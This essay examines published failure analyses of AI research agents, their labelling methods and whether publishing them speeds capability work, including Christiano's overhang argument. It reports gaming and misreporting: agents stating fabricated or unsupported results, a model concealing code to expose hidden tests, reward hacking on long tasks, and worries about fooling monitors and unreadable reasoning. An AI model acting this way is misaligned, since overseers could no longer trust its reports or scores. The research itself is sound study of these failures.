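# Published failure analyses of AI research agents and their effect on capability work

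## What a failure analysis of a research agent contains

A research agent is a language model that uses tools to do research over many steps with little human help. Given a question, a computer and a budget, it plans the work, searches the literature, writes code, runs experiments, reads the results and drafts a paper. The agents that attract the most attention do machine learning research. Many forecasts of explosive AI progress assume that AI systems will soon do this work on their own, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence for this ability as thin. Several research groups now publish detailed accounts of how research agents fail.

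An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, which is the software around the model (prompts, tools, memory, control loop) that lets it act. Many engineers call the scaffold a "harness", and *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as one harness paired with one model. A trajectory is the full record of one run: the agent's reasoning, its tool calls, the code it wrote, the outputs and the final report. Trajectories are long, averaging 92 steps in that paper, and a careful reader must also open the files that the agent left on disk.

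A failure mode is a way of going wrong that recurs across several runs, such as stopping as soon as a first draft exists. A single crash does not count. A failure analysis examines agents' trajectories to find where, how often and why they fail, rather than only giving a score.

Benchmarks give an agent a fixed list of tasks and score it by the share it solves. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, make the usual complaint that a developer who sees a 14% success rate on a set of IT-repair tasks learns that the agent mostly failed, but not whether it forgot what it was doing, invented a command or never stopped. Scores can also be wrong in ways that nobody notices without the logs. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks of an airline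 customer-service benchmark. Once they dropped those tasks, the average share that agents solved on all five of five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that a ready-made agent distributed with the same family of benchmarks had real test examples in its prompt, an error that would inflate scores.

### From runs to counts

Failure analyses of research agents have no fixed standard yet. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure based on current practice at the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart, the evaluation group METR and elsewhere, and several published analyses follow a similar one.

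A failure analysis of a research agent begins with collecting runs. Fei and colleagues built 100 tasks from published papers, withheld the papers' findings, and gave every task to eight combinations of scaffold and model, producing 800 trajectories. They kept the code, data and logs as well as the final reports, because an agent may report a method that its code never carries out, and a reader couldn't detect this from the report alone.

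People then read the transcripts. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading some in full and only the beginning and end of others, choosing transcripts with a range of lengths and scores, and looking out for odd cases such as a suspiciously fast success. Readers have to interpret where a chain of errors began and what set it off because, as *Failure as a Process* (2026) observes of coding agents, a log lists every action but does not mark either.

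To build categories, analysts write down whatever looks wrong in the runs, sort the notes into patterns, and split or merge the patterns until further reading turns up nothing new. Fei and colleagues ended with 45 categories. The number of labels allowed per run changes what a figure such as "a third of failures" means. *AgentRx* (2026) assigns one category to each failed run, for the step it treats as critical. Fei and colleagues attach every label that applies, which produced 12,712 labels over 800 runs, or about 16 per run.

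Labelling the 170 trajectories in *AgentRx* took 62.5 hours of human work, about 22 minutes each. Because labelling is this slow, teams often have people label a sample, adjust a second language model until its labels resemble the human ones, and use that model to label the rest. In Fei and colleagues' study, three experts labelled 50 runs, and a model with access to all the files labelled the full 800.

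The last part of a failure analysis is the counting, for which successful runs matter as much as failed ones. Sebin and colleagues found that one model repeated its steps in over 90% of its successful runs, so anyone who had read only the failed runs might have blamed the repetition. In their paper on log analysis, Kirgis and colleagues advise analysts to compare how common a behaviour is in successes and in failures, and to make no causal claim without an experiment.

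### Checking agreement with Cohen's kappa

If two readers label the same runs differently, the counts depend on who did the reading. The usual check is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of runs on which they agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels at random in the same proportions as before.

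Suppose two readers mark whether the agent stopped too early in each of 50 runs. Both say yes to 15 runs and both say no to 25. In the remaining 10, each reader says yes to five that the other marks no. They agree on 40 of the 50 runs, so the observed agreement, Pₒ, is 0.80. Each reader said yes to 20 runs (40%) and no to 30 (60%), so by chance they would both say yes 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of the time and both say no 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the time. The agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is the sum, 0.52, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58.

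When the fault is rare, raw agreement of 80% can hide the fact that the readers never found it in the same run. If each reader says yes to only five of the 50 runs, and never to the same one, they still agree on 40, all of them cases where both said no. But Pₑ rises to 0.82 and kappa is −0.11, slightly worse than guessing.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. A widely used scale labels 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect, though *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that applies the scale, acknowledges that the bands are arbitrary. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), two separate panels labelled 182 failed runs with a kappa of 0.66. The language model that took over the labelling had a kappa of 0.51 against the panels' combined verdict. Fei and colleagues report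 0.85 among their experts and 0.75 between the experts and the model. The experts reached 0.85 in the fifth round, after discussing their disagreements and refining the categories, so two newcomers using the same list would probably agree less.

Labels with high agreement can still be wrong, because two readers can make the same mistake. Agreement also tends to be lower on the labels that matter most for diagnosis. In *ATBench* (2026), a study of unsafe agent behaviour, three annotators labelled 50 runs. They matched the final labels 80 to 88% of the time on where the risk came from and what harm it could do, but 60 to 72% of the time on how the agent had failed. Fei and colleagues are likewise less confident in their patterns that require judging the depth of an agent's thinking, such as premature stopping.

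### Symptom, cause and remedy

A failure analysis can stop at any of three levels of detail, and an invented case shows the difference. An agent has five days and $1,000 of computing credit to find out whether a new way of filtering training data improves a small language model. It tries the filter on one dataset, sees no gain, writes up a negative result and submits its paper after 26 hours with $720 unspent. (There are real cousins: both main runs in Kirgis and colleagues' study of open-ended research ended with less than half of the budget for model calls used.)

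The symptom level of a failure analysis records what went wrong. For example, the agent might have submitted with more than half of its money left in 14 of 20 runs, usually within an hour of completing a first draft.

A failure analysis identifies the cause of the failure. The analyst notices that the scaffold's instructions tell the agent to submit "when the report is complete". The agent checks its balance often while experiments are running and stops checking once it starts writing. A built-in reviewer rejects every draft, but the agent can submit anyway.

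The remedy is a change that would prevent the fault. For example, the scaffold could decide when to stop, instead of the agent. It would reject a submission and require a new experiment if more than a fifth of the budget remained and the latest review was negative.

A developer who knows only the symptom of a failure must still work out its cause and remedy, while one who has the remedy can start changing the code. But the evidence usually gets weaker from symptom to cause to remedy. Anyone with the logs can count how many runs ended early. The cause is an interpretation of those logs, and competent readers can disagree about it. Kirgis and colleagues all saw their agents respond badly to criticism of a research design, but they could not agree whether to call the problem a lack of creativity, short-sightedness or deciding too early. The remedy is a guess until someone makes the change and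 runs the agent again, but analysts publish remedies anyway. Sebin and colleagues, writing about IT agents, tell developers to put stopping rules outside the model, and describe their results as a "concrete engineering roadmap".

The levels also overlap, because a symptom can suggest its own fix. Most programmers who read "it stops with money left" would think of "don't let it stop" within a minute. "It never considers a second hypothesis" is also a symptom, but it doesn't suggest such an easy fix.

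### Scaffold-level and model-level faults

How easily the hypothetical agent can be repaired depends on why it stopped, and the symptom is the same whether the fault is scaffold-level or model-level. A scaffold-level fault can be removed by changing the software around the model. If the agent stopped because it was instructed to submit a complete report, someone could rewrite that instruction in an afternoon. But the instruction may be harmless, and the model may not understand what it could do with four more days and $720. In that case the fault is model-level, and removing it takes a differently trained model. Refusing the agent's submissions would keep it working, but it might spend the money polishing sentences or rerunning the same small test.

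These terms classify faults by what it takes to fix them, which may differ from what caused them. A weakness of the model still counts as scaffold-level if software can compensate for it. Fei and colleagues describe agents that write in their own review that a result is unsound and then report it anyway. A scaffold could block the report until the result or the claim changes. But when an agent never thinks of a second hypothesis, the trajectory contains nothing for the software to detect, and Fei and colleagues regard that fault as one to fix in the model.

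Analysts try to distinguish model failures from scaffold failures by swapping parts. If the same model stops failing in a new scaffold, the old scaffold was at fault, and if it keeps failing in the same way across scaffolds, analysts suspect the model. This works best when only one part changes at a time, but published swaps often change more than one. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their two research questions with another company's model in that company's own scaffold, and saw many of the same failures. Those failures are therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of the first set-up, although some other scaffold might still help.

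Fei and colleagues attribute the main deficit to the models, because the same patterns recur in all eight of their combinations of model and scaffold. But six of the eight used the same scaffold, Claude Code, and the other two changed both the scaffold and the model, so no model appears in two scaffolds. The recurrence fits a weakness common to current models, but it also fits one common to current scaffolds, since none of them forces an agent to act on its own review. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether a better scaffold could close the gap.

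### The roadmap effect

A forecaster who learns from a failure analysis that agents abandon projects early can better estimate how soon AI research could run without people, and an official weighing new rules may want to know this too. An engineer who builds research agents may learn from the same analysis what to fix next. Whether researchers should publish these analyses, and in how much detail, depends on how much helping engineers speeds up the automation of AI research, and on whether the benefit to other readers justifies that speedup.

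The roadmap effect is how much publishing a failure analysis speeds up capability work, which is the work of making AI systems able to do more. Measuring it would require comparing what happened after publication with what would have happened without it, and only the first can be observed.

Suppose an analysis of the invented agent appears in March, and in April a developer adds the check on unspent money. The effect of publication is how much sooner the repair happened because of it. If the developer's own staff would have found the problem in their logs and repaired it by June, the effect is two months. If they had instead repaired it in February, the effect is zero, even if they later cite the analysis. The effect can also be negative, when a confident but mistaken diagnosis leads engineers to rebuild the wrong component. And a repair counts only to the extent that it speeds up capability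 work. If the agent now spends all its money on badly designed experiments, the developer may have gained very little.

Outsiders can sometimes find out when a developer fixed a problem, but they have no record of when the developer would have fixed it without the published analysis. A failure analysis does not show this, because it only describes what agents did. Any estimate of its effect on the developer's roadmap therefore rests partly on inference from what developers can already see in their own logs and how easily a diagnosis leads to a working fix.

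## The case that published diagnoses guide capability work

Most ideas for improving a research agent fail. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Weco AI let an automated system rewrite one of the company's research agents for eight days. The system proposed 99 new versions and kept seven. The other 92 crashed or scored no better than the version already in place. If more than nine in ten attempts fail, a correct diagnosis of what is holding agents back should save readers a lot of work, even those who would eventually have found the fault themselves.

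A better scaffold can also improve an agent as much as a better model does. Srikanth and colleagues tested the original agent and the final rewrite with several models on ten programming-contest problems. On the same budget, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 in the rewritten scaffold, while the much more expensive Fable 5 scored 1,796 in the original one. The gains from the rewrite were smaller on machine-learning competitions, and with Fable 5 they were too small to tell from noise. So a report that led engineers to the right scaffold change could, at best, help as much as a model upgrade.

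Published diagnoses might guide capability work in five ways. An engineer might make the change a report suggests. A developer might train its model against the fault. A report might change which problem developers think they should solve next. Software that improves agents automatically might take it as input. Developers who are behind might learn from it what the leaders already know. Each of these has some real example to support it, but in most of the examples developers used their own failure records, so it is conjecture that an outsider's published analysis would have the same effect.

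### Repairs to the scaffold

Some published findings are close to being repair instructions. In 82.5% of the runs that Fei and colleagues studied, agents reported conclusions that the agents' own reviews had faulted. In 72.1%, the code did not do what the report described, and the files that showed the mismatch were in the agent's own directory. Fei and colleagues think stronger models are unlikely to remove unsupported claims of this kind, because agents can already compare a report with the files and lack only a requirement to do so before the report goes out. An engineer who accepts that diagnosis knows to write software that enforces the comparison.

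The same paper breaks the results down by system and recommends using the breakdowns to guide mitigation. Its automated judge found made-up results in 36 of the 100 runs by Qwen3.7-max and in three of the 100 by Opus 4.8, which gives Qwen's developers a specific problem to fix.

The clearest documented case of published diagnoses guiding capability work is AIRA₂, a research agent built to remove bottlenecks that earlier research had described. The self-checking requirement is still only a proposal.

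Other findings are harder to turn into a fix than they first appear. One agent in Fei and colleagues' study was scored on its average over six physics problems, and a score of −12.1 on one of them was pulling the average down. The agent identified that problem in the log, made one attempt at it, concluded that the data were too limited, and spent the rest of the budget raising its score on a problem it had already won from +0.38 to +0.79. A rule that sends the agent back to its worst problem is an obvious repair, but it would also waste the budget if the data really were too limited, and the scaffold has no way to determine whether they were.

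### Training against the fault

A developer can also try to train a fault out of the model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Hint Distillation*, turned failure records into training data for software engineering, a neighbouring field to research. Their model first attempted about 2,400 real programming tasks. A second model read each failed attempt alongside the correct solution and wrote a two- or three-sentence hint, for example that the fix belongs in a particular function. The first model then tried again with the hint, and the researchers trained it on the successful attempts, repeating the process for three rounds. After training, the model worked without hints.

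On a standard test of 500 programming problems, one model's score rose from 43.0% to 51.2%. Training it only on its own unaided successes raised the score to 44.0%, and the best rival method reached 45.8%. A second model's score rose from 35.2% to 42.0%. The model that wrote the hints was worse at these tasks than the model it helped, so the gain probably came from reading failures with the answer available rather than from copying a stronger programmer.

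Wang and colleagues also did something much closer to a failure analysis. They had another model read 60 failed runs and sort the causes into three types: choosing a wrong strategy, getting stuck on an approach that wasn't working, and making errors of execution. This analysis was separate from the training, which used hints drawn from individual failures and wasn't aimed at the three types. Both the hints and the analysis were produced in-house, as the two lead authors were interns at the AI developer Moonshot AI, which supplied the computing. The study is therefore good evidence that diagnosing failures helps with training, but weak evidence that somebody else's diagnosis would help.

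Wang and colleagues attribute much of their gain to training the model on runs it had produced itself. Two rival methods, which used an expert model to choose or write some of the steps, solved slightly more of the previously failed tasks, but the models trained on the results did worse. The 800 labelled runs that Fei and colleagues released come from other companies' systems, and most contain serious faults, so a developer would probably gain little by training a model to imitate them.

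Labelled runs could be more useful for teaching a second model to recognise faults. A developer could then reward its agent for runs in which that model finds none. This is conjecture, and it could run into trouble because, as Fei and colleagues point out, any new score becomes something to game. One of their agents had to learn to solve a family of equations from training data. It found the exact solution for one case in the task's instructions, submitted that formula and never opened the data. Its error was close to zero. An agent rewarded for passing a fault detector might likewise learn to write reports that look consistent.

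Developers can use published tasks in training more easily than published diagnoses. METR (2026), a note by one of the main researchers behind METR's work on long tasks, observes that anything a computer can grade automatically can become a training environment, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, points out that only 14 of METR's tasks would take a person between one and four hours, the range that mattered most that year, and that the tasks' topics were public. A developer who wanted a better result could commission similar tasks and train on them. The post's author does not claim that any developer has done this to get a better result, and thinks developers train on such tasks for other reasons.

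A failure analysis released with its tasks is more useful to a developer than the written analysis alone. Of the 100 tasks released by Fei and colleagues, 30 have a numerical target that software could use as a reward. The other 70, which most resemble research, are open-ended, and nothing in the environment shows an agent whether it is making progress.

### What developers treat as the next problem

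A report might have an effect without containing anything new. In *Information Hazards* (2011), a paper on how true information can cause harm, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes idea hazards from attention hazards. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates a risk by spreading, even without the details needed to carry it out. An attention hazard arises when pointing to something people already know increases the risk. Someone who wants to do harm has many options to search through, and pointing out the promising ones shortens the search.

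Bostrom was writing about adversaries. Most agent developers are not adversaries, but they face a similar search. An experienced team will not be surprised to read that agents overclaim or stop early. It probably has a long list of such complaints and enough people to work on only a few. Fei and colleagues assign 92.1% of their failure labels to three groups of causes and the remaining 7.9% to crashes and other engineering faults. They trace all three groups to one deficit, the lack of a loop in which the agent checks its work, revises it and questions its methods. They describe this loop as "a capacity that next-generation language models will need for genuine scientific discovery". A team that accepts this diagnosis knows which complaint to work on first. There is no documented case of a team changing its priorities as a result.

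There is more testimony about METR's time horizon, which estimates the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete half of the time. This score doesn't explain failures, but it concerns the same ability to work for long periods that failure analyses of research agents examine. According to the METR (2026) note, the measurements attracted "lots of attention". *How to game the METR plot* says they shifted the field towards caring about long tasks. Its author also suspects, from anecdotes, that they influenced significant investment decisions, but admits to never having been in the boardrooms.

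In online discussion of the time horizon, one critic called it almost the last measure laboratories should optimise, because it rewards acting independently for long periods on tasks relevant to AI self-improvement. The critic accepted that laboratories run similar tests privately, but objected to giving them a prominent public number to compete on.

A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that AI companies already believe in self-improving AI and openly aim for it, while the public does not, so the measurements mostly inform people who were not already convinced. If the measurements' main effect were to attract investment, the employee expected that companies would be asking METR how to make their models more agentic, business customers would choose between models by time horizon, and public or leaked company roadmaps would set targets such as a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter.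 The employee contrasted this with the semiconductor industry, where Moore's law probably sped up progress by helping companies plan for the next generation of chips, and said such planning is much harder with a time horizon. METR had also taken some precautions, such as publishing no leaderboard and keeping many tasks private.

Someone at a frontier developer said the company cares about long tasks and AI research for its own reasons, not because of METR's benchmark.

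This reply makes a large effect look unlikely, since METR would certainly notice if companies came asking for advice. But a modest effect is still possible. Companies can keep their roadmaps private, and if the time horizon only influenced a few decisions about hiring or computing budgets, none of these signs would appear. An employee also may not know what persuaded the people who set the budget.

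A researcher who was testing whether language models can do science did not want to make them better at it, let alone publish how. Standard techniques, such as showing the model a few worked examples, seemed acceptable to the researcher, but repeatedly improving the scaffold seemed to cross into capability work.

A reader replied that the researcher was worrying about the wrong thing, because benchmarks and good results on them push capabilities much more than any scaffold an evaluator is likely to build. The reader's example was Sakana AI's automated scientist. The reader thought its scaffold mattered less than the common knowledge it created that language models could more or less carry out research from start to finish. In Bostrom's terms, the researcher was worried about ideas and the reader about attention. Neither offered measurements. If the reader is right, removing the remedies from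 a failure analysis would leave much of its influence intact, because other people would still learn that the problem is important.

### Software that reads failure records

An automated improver can use a failure analysis once the file is in its folder, while an engineer has to find the analysis, believe it and have time to act on it. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) built an improver around a coding agent that can read the code, scores and full run logs of every scaffold tried so far. The agent searches these files, works out what probably went wrong and writes a new scaffold. The system tests the new scaffold, adds the results to the folder and starts again. A typical search tries about 60 scaffolds and takes a few hours. In the most demanding setting, the agent reads a median of 82 files before each proposal.

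The logs show the coding agent diagnosing failures as well as trying changes. In one search, two early candidates combined changes to the program's structure with changes to the instructions given to the model, and both did worse than before. The agent identified the shared instruction changes as the likely cause and tested the structural changes separately. It later added a feature without altering the existing ones, which produced the best scaffold of that search. On a benchmark of 89 difficult computing tasks, the agent's scaffold scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6, against 74.7% for the best hand-built scaffold it had started from. Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, so the scaffold may be partly tailored to them.

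One of their experiments bears directly on published analyses. They ran the improver on a text-classification problem with three levels of information about earlier attempts, always including the code:

| What the improver could read | Median accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Scores and written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Scores and full logs | 50.0% | 56.7% |

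Summaries of what had happened made almost no difference, but full logs made a large one. Lee and colleagues suspect that summaries leave out the details needed for a diagnosis.

A failure analysis is a kind of summary, so on this evidence an automated improver would get little from the paper and much more from the logs released with it. The comparison is limited, because a language model wrote the summaries, and a careful human analysis of hundreds of runs may contain more. The logs also came from the same scaffolds the improver was trying to repair. Logs from someone else's agent would be less relevant, and the experiment did not include them.

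The system from Weco AI works in a similar way. An outer agent reads earlier versions of the research agent, their grades and the files left by their evaluations, and then rewrites the code. Over the eight days, the research agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. The final version also keeps records of its own failures, copying up to three recurring error messages into the instructions for later attempts when at least 15% of its attempted solutions contain bugs.

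None of this relied on a published failure analysis. Srikanth and colleagues cite one, Trehan and Chopra's catalogue of recurring failures in automated research, but only in their survey of related work. It would be easy to put such a catalogue in the outer agent's folder, and there is some reason to think it would help at the start of a search. *MoMHa* (2026), which builds on the same improvement loop as Lee and colleagues, describes rediscovering a field's habits from raw logs as the step that dominates the early rounds when an improver starts with no prior knowledge. A written account might let the improver skip some of that step. This is still a guess, but a developer could test it with little effort.

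### From leaders to followers

The leading developers probably learn the least from a published analysis, because they have the most runs of their own to read. A smaller company or a university group may not be able to afford 800 long runs on eight systems, or the experts to label them. *How to game the METR plot* similarly suggests that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek could overtake others on METR's measure by collecting training problems in machine learning and cybersecurity, the two areas that dominate it.

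Scaffold repairs developed with one model seem to help other models too. Weco AI selected its rewritten agent using one model, and the agent also improved the performance of two others on the programming-contest problems. Lee and colleagues found a way of looking up solved examples that raised the accuracy of five models on olympiad mathematics by an average of 4.7 percentage points, although the search for this method had not used four of them. A follower who learns of a good repair can therefore expect some benefit without having the leader's model.

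Published code spreads quickly between groups. For the computing tasks, Lee and colleagues started their search from two scaffolds that other teams had published. They released their work in March 2026, and by October *HERO* (2026) had reused the code with GPT-5 as the improver and adapted it to four new benchmarks. Other groups have a harder time picking up what developers keep private. Only one scaffold using the same model beat Lee and colleagues' scaffold. It scored 81.8%, and they could not reproduce that score from its public code.

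These examples concern working software, which a follower can run on the day it is released. With a failure analysis, the follower still has to build the fix, and no comparable case shows a leading developer's failure analysis helping a follower in the same way. Even if one did help a follower catch up, that alone would not advance the frontier. The most capable systems would arrive sooner only if the follower then overtook the leaders, or if the leaders sped up because a competitor was catching up.

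## The case for publishing failure analyses openly

Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (July 2023) gives the fullest argument for openness about what agents can and cannot do. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had supported the evaluation group ARC Evals (later METR) from its early days, and he wrote the post to explain why he was urging it to publish more. He wanted evaluators to share their tasks, their results and what they had noticed about agents' strengths and weaknesses. He was also willing for them to publish small improvements in agent design where these were hard to separate from the results. Failure analyses today contain much the same material, including some remedies.

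### Christiano's argument

Christiano mainly argues that people will handle AI more safely if they understand what it can do. A developer that underestimates its own system will spend too little on security. Even a careful developer can go wrong if it assumes, for example, that the system cannot tell a test from real use. Governments also react to what they believe AI can do. Christiano expected that, unless a dramatic accident came first, information about capabilities would be an extremely important influence on policy and would affect policy more than investment. He guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk of AI takeover by "tens of percent".

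These examples all concern people who underestimate AI, whereas a failure analysis mostly lists weaknesses. Some readers will be less worried after reading one, and they may be wrong if the next model no longer has those weaknesses. But reading failed runs can also correct an underestimate. When METR (2026) compared several scaffolds in February, a researcher read the runs that had gone surprisingly badly and found that the scoring code had rejected correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks.

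Christiano accepted that sharing would also speed up AI development. People might invest more if they learned that models were better than they had thought, and understanding models' limitations better could help researchers make progress (the roadmap effect). He expected both effects to be small. He argued that people who work with language models already have a good feel for what the models get wrong, so a written account mostly informs everyone else. In his view, companies were already pushing hard enough to run short of computing power and trained scientists, so more enthusiasm would add little. He also thought recent progress had come from larger models and general gains in efficiency, and had depended little on detailed knowledge of what models could and couldn't do.

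He also doubted that many ideas depend on one particular person having them. His example was chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Several people discovered this independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI's staff had discussed it before training the model. If that is typical, somebody will soon notice that agents give up early, even if no paper points it out.

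Christiano estimated, in what he called a wild guess, that the benefits of sharing information about machine learning in general are 5 to 10 times the harm from acceleration. He gave two further arguments that the harm would be even smaller for agents.

The first was that agents were an unusually safe kind of AI. Agents in 2023 split tasks into steps that a person could read, and chose each step largely by predicting what a person would do or approve of. Better agents would also let developers reach a given level of ability with a weaker model, which Christiano thought was less likely to be secretly pursuing its own goals.

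His other argument was about timing, and it is the reason he was unsure whether speeding up agents would do any harm at all.

### The overhang and its arithmetic

An overhang is a stock of easy improvements that developers haven't made yet but could make quickly once they invested in them. Christiano worried that companies were spending billions on larger models and perhaps only millions on agents. If agents turned out to matter, companies would invest heavily in them later and make all the easy improvements within a short time, using more powerful models. Faster progress now would slow that later progress, because fewer easy improvements would remain.

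Suppose that a published analysis brings AI progress forward by one day. Society loses a day in which it could have prepared. Later it gets back r days, because some of the easy improvements have gone, and each of those days is worth v of today's. Measured in today's days, the net effect is

net = rv − 1

Christiano guessed that half of each lost day comes back later (r = 0.5) and that a later day is worth twice as much as a day lost now (v = 2). He thought later days would be worth more because researchers could study dangerous behaviour in real systems and governments would pay more attention as AI improves. With his numbers, the net effect is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0. Powerful AI still arrives half a day sooner, but the half day that comes back is worth as much as the full day lost.

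He was sympathetic to values of r anywhere from 0 to 0.9, and he thought v might be well above 2. The result changes a great deal within those ranges:

| r | Net if v = 2 | Net if v = 4 | What this value of r assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.8 | The advance removes a bottleneck and brings powerful AI forward by more than a day |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | Later progress is as fast as it would have been anyway, so the lost day never comes back |
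| 0.5 | 0 | +1 | Half of the gain is something that later investment would have produced anyway |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +2.6 | Developers would have made almost all of the gain soon, as soon as money arrived |

The trade breaks even when r equals 1/v. If a later day is worth four days now, society needs to get back only a quarter of a day for each day it loses.

The negative row comes from a footnote by Christiano. He points out that r must average zero over all kinds of progress, since speeding up everything by one day brings powerful AI forward by exactly one day. He expected r to be above zero in areas with little investment, which have the most room to expand later, and below zero in areas that already have a lot of money. He put r for computing hardware well below zero. The argument therefore works for agents only if developers are neglecting them compared with other routes to better AI.

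Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), published five months before Christiano's post, rejects this kind of reasoning altogether. It argues that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from AI should regard faster public progress as "obviously bad". It accepts that there may be exceptions, but they would need much stronger evidence than people usually ask for, and a guess that r lies between 0 and 0.9 would probably not be enough.

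In the discussion of Conjecture's post, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI progress, said the group had looked at AI and other technologies to see whether progress slows after a large advance. Progress seemed to continue at the same percentage rate, which would put r near zero. But the data were limited, the group had done no rigorous statistics, and the researcher still guessed that faster AI progress now leads to slower progress later. Conjecture's side raised a separate concern, which the formula does not account for, that an advance can determine what kind of AI everybody builds. They thought GPT-2 and GPT-3 had done this by drawing attention to scale, and that the field could otherwise have taken a safer path.

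### Objections from Christiano's readers

The most detailed criticism of Christiano's post concerned his claim that agents are safe. The critic pointed out that AutoGPT, a well-known agent of the time that divided goals into subtasks, did not work. The critic expected developers to train agents end to end instead, rewarding a model for the final result of a complicated task and letting it work out the steps itself. Such a model would do more of its reasoning internally, where nobody could read it, and the critic considered this one of the worst ways to build AI that people need to control.

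Christiano replied that models already did better when they reasoned in writing and used tools as people do, and he expected this advantage to grow. He guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference, and offered to bet on the trend. He was less sure about more elaborate ways of dividing up a task, and gave a 50% chance that they would help about as much as written reasoning had. He also edited the post to clarify that he was defending knowledge that helps engineers build better scaffolds, as opposed to better end-to-end training.

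Another reader questioned his view that agents would probably become very useful before serious reward hacking appeared. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The reader described an agent whose actions need a second model's approval, and suggested that the agent might learn to propose whatever fools that model.

The overhang argument also drew an objection from one reader, who wrote that investment in agents uses up easy improvements but teaches developers how to build agents, so they will get more out of stronger models when those arrive. That would lower r. Christiano had already mentioned a similar claim in a footnote, saying that the previous ten years of AI seemed to him to point the other way, but that he had not seen anyone set out the opposing view properly.

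One commenter thought Christiano had put too little weight on the simpler question of what people would have done anyway. If somebody is about to release a reckless agent, testing a similar one in a controlled setting first is an improvement, even if Christiano was entirely wrong about overhangs. Building a better agent than anyone would otherwise have tried is much harder to defend. The same reasoning favours reports on agents already in wide use over reports for which evaluators had to invent a stronger agent to study.

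### Christiano's premises in 2026

Christiano was describing the agents of 2023, and developers have since changed how they build agents. He argued that speeding up their development would do little harm, partly because their steps were readable, they showed no serious reward hacking, and investment in them was low.

Developers have moved in the direction the critic predicted. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how reinforcement learning became a new focus of scaling from 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and a training program rewards the attempts that succeed. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of agent research, traces a similar shift from tool use that outside software directs step by step to tool use that the model learns in training.

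The models still write out their reasoning, so a person can usually read some account of what an agent is doing. It is uncertain how long this will last. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning produce readable reasoning without being rewarded for it, but that this reasoning is less informative to a monitor on harder tasks and often stops improving or gets worse during long training. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes a growing body of research on replacing part of the written reasoning with internal numerical states, which require less computation but which nobody can read directly.

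Scaffolds remain readable too, since they are ordinary code, but people no longer write all of them. In *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026), an optimiser starts from a nearly empty scaffold and adds to it while the model and tools stay fixed, much as Weco AI's system rewrote a research agent. Christiano trusted scaffolds because people had designed the connections between the parts. He thought an agent was less likely to have hidden goals the more it relied on these connections and the less it relied on optimised ones. That reason for trust doesn't apply to code written by an optimiser, even though engineers can still read the code.

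Christiano also expected that understanding how agents work would be of little use for systems that learn end to end. *SENTINEL* (2026) presents a training method that relies on such understanding. The method identifies specific failure modes in the current model's failed runs, generates new tasks that target them and uses those tasks in the next round of reinforcement learning. The failures are the developer's own, as with Wang and colleagues' hints. Even so, the shift to end-to-end training has not made failure analysis irrelevant to capability work, contrary to what Christiano's argument would suggest.

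METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested on its standard scaffold. In one task, the model revealed the hidden tests by concealing code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time if cheating counted as failure, and tasks of more than 270 hours if it counted as success, but did not consider either number a robust measurement. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation for GPT-5.6 that the model has sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

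Reward hacking seems to get worse on longer tasks. *SpecBench* (2026) measures it in programming projects of different sizes. Its worst-case measure of hacking was 21 percentage points in projects of under 10,000 lines and reached 100 in projects of over 25,000 lines. More capable models hacked less on this benchmark, but they did not stop. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) found attempts at reward hacking on 15 of the 20 very long software tasks it audited. None of the attempts earned any reward, so careful graders can still catch them. An attempted exploit used between 5% and 45% as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as honest work on the same task.

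Christiano may still have been right about what causes reward hacking. He did not expect it to be serious, because nobody had to give the agents of 2023 a measurable goal. Then developers began to reward models for measurable results. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two closely related DeepSeek models on identical tasks and finds substantially more hacking in the one with more reinforcement learning. A comparison of two models can't settle the question, but this one fits his reasoning. His mistake was to expect developers to gain little from this kind of training.

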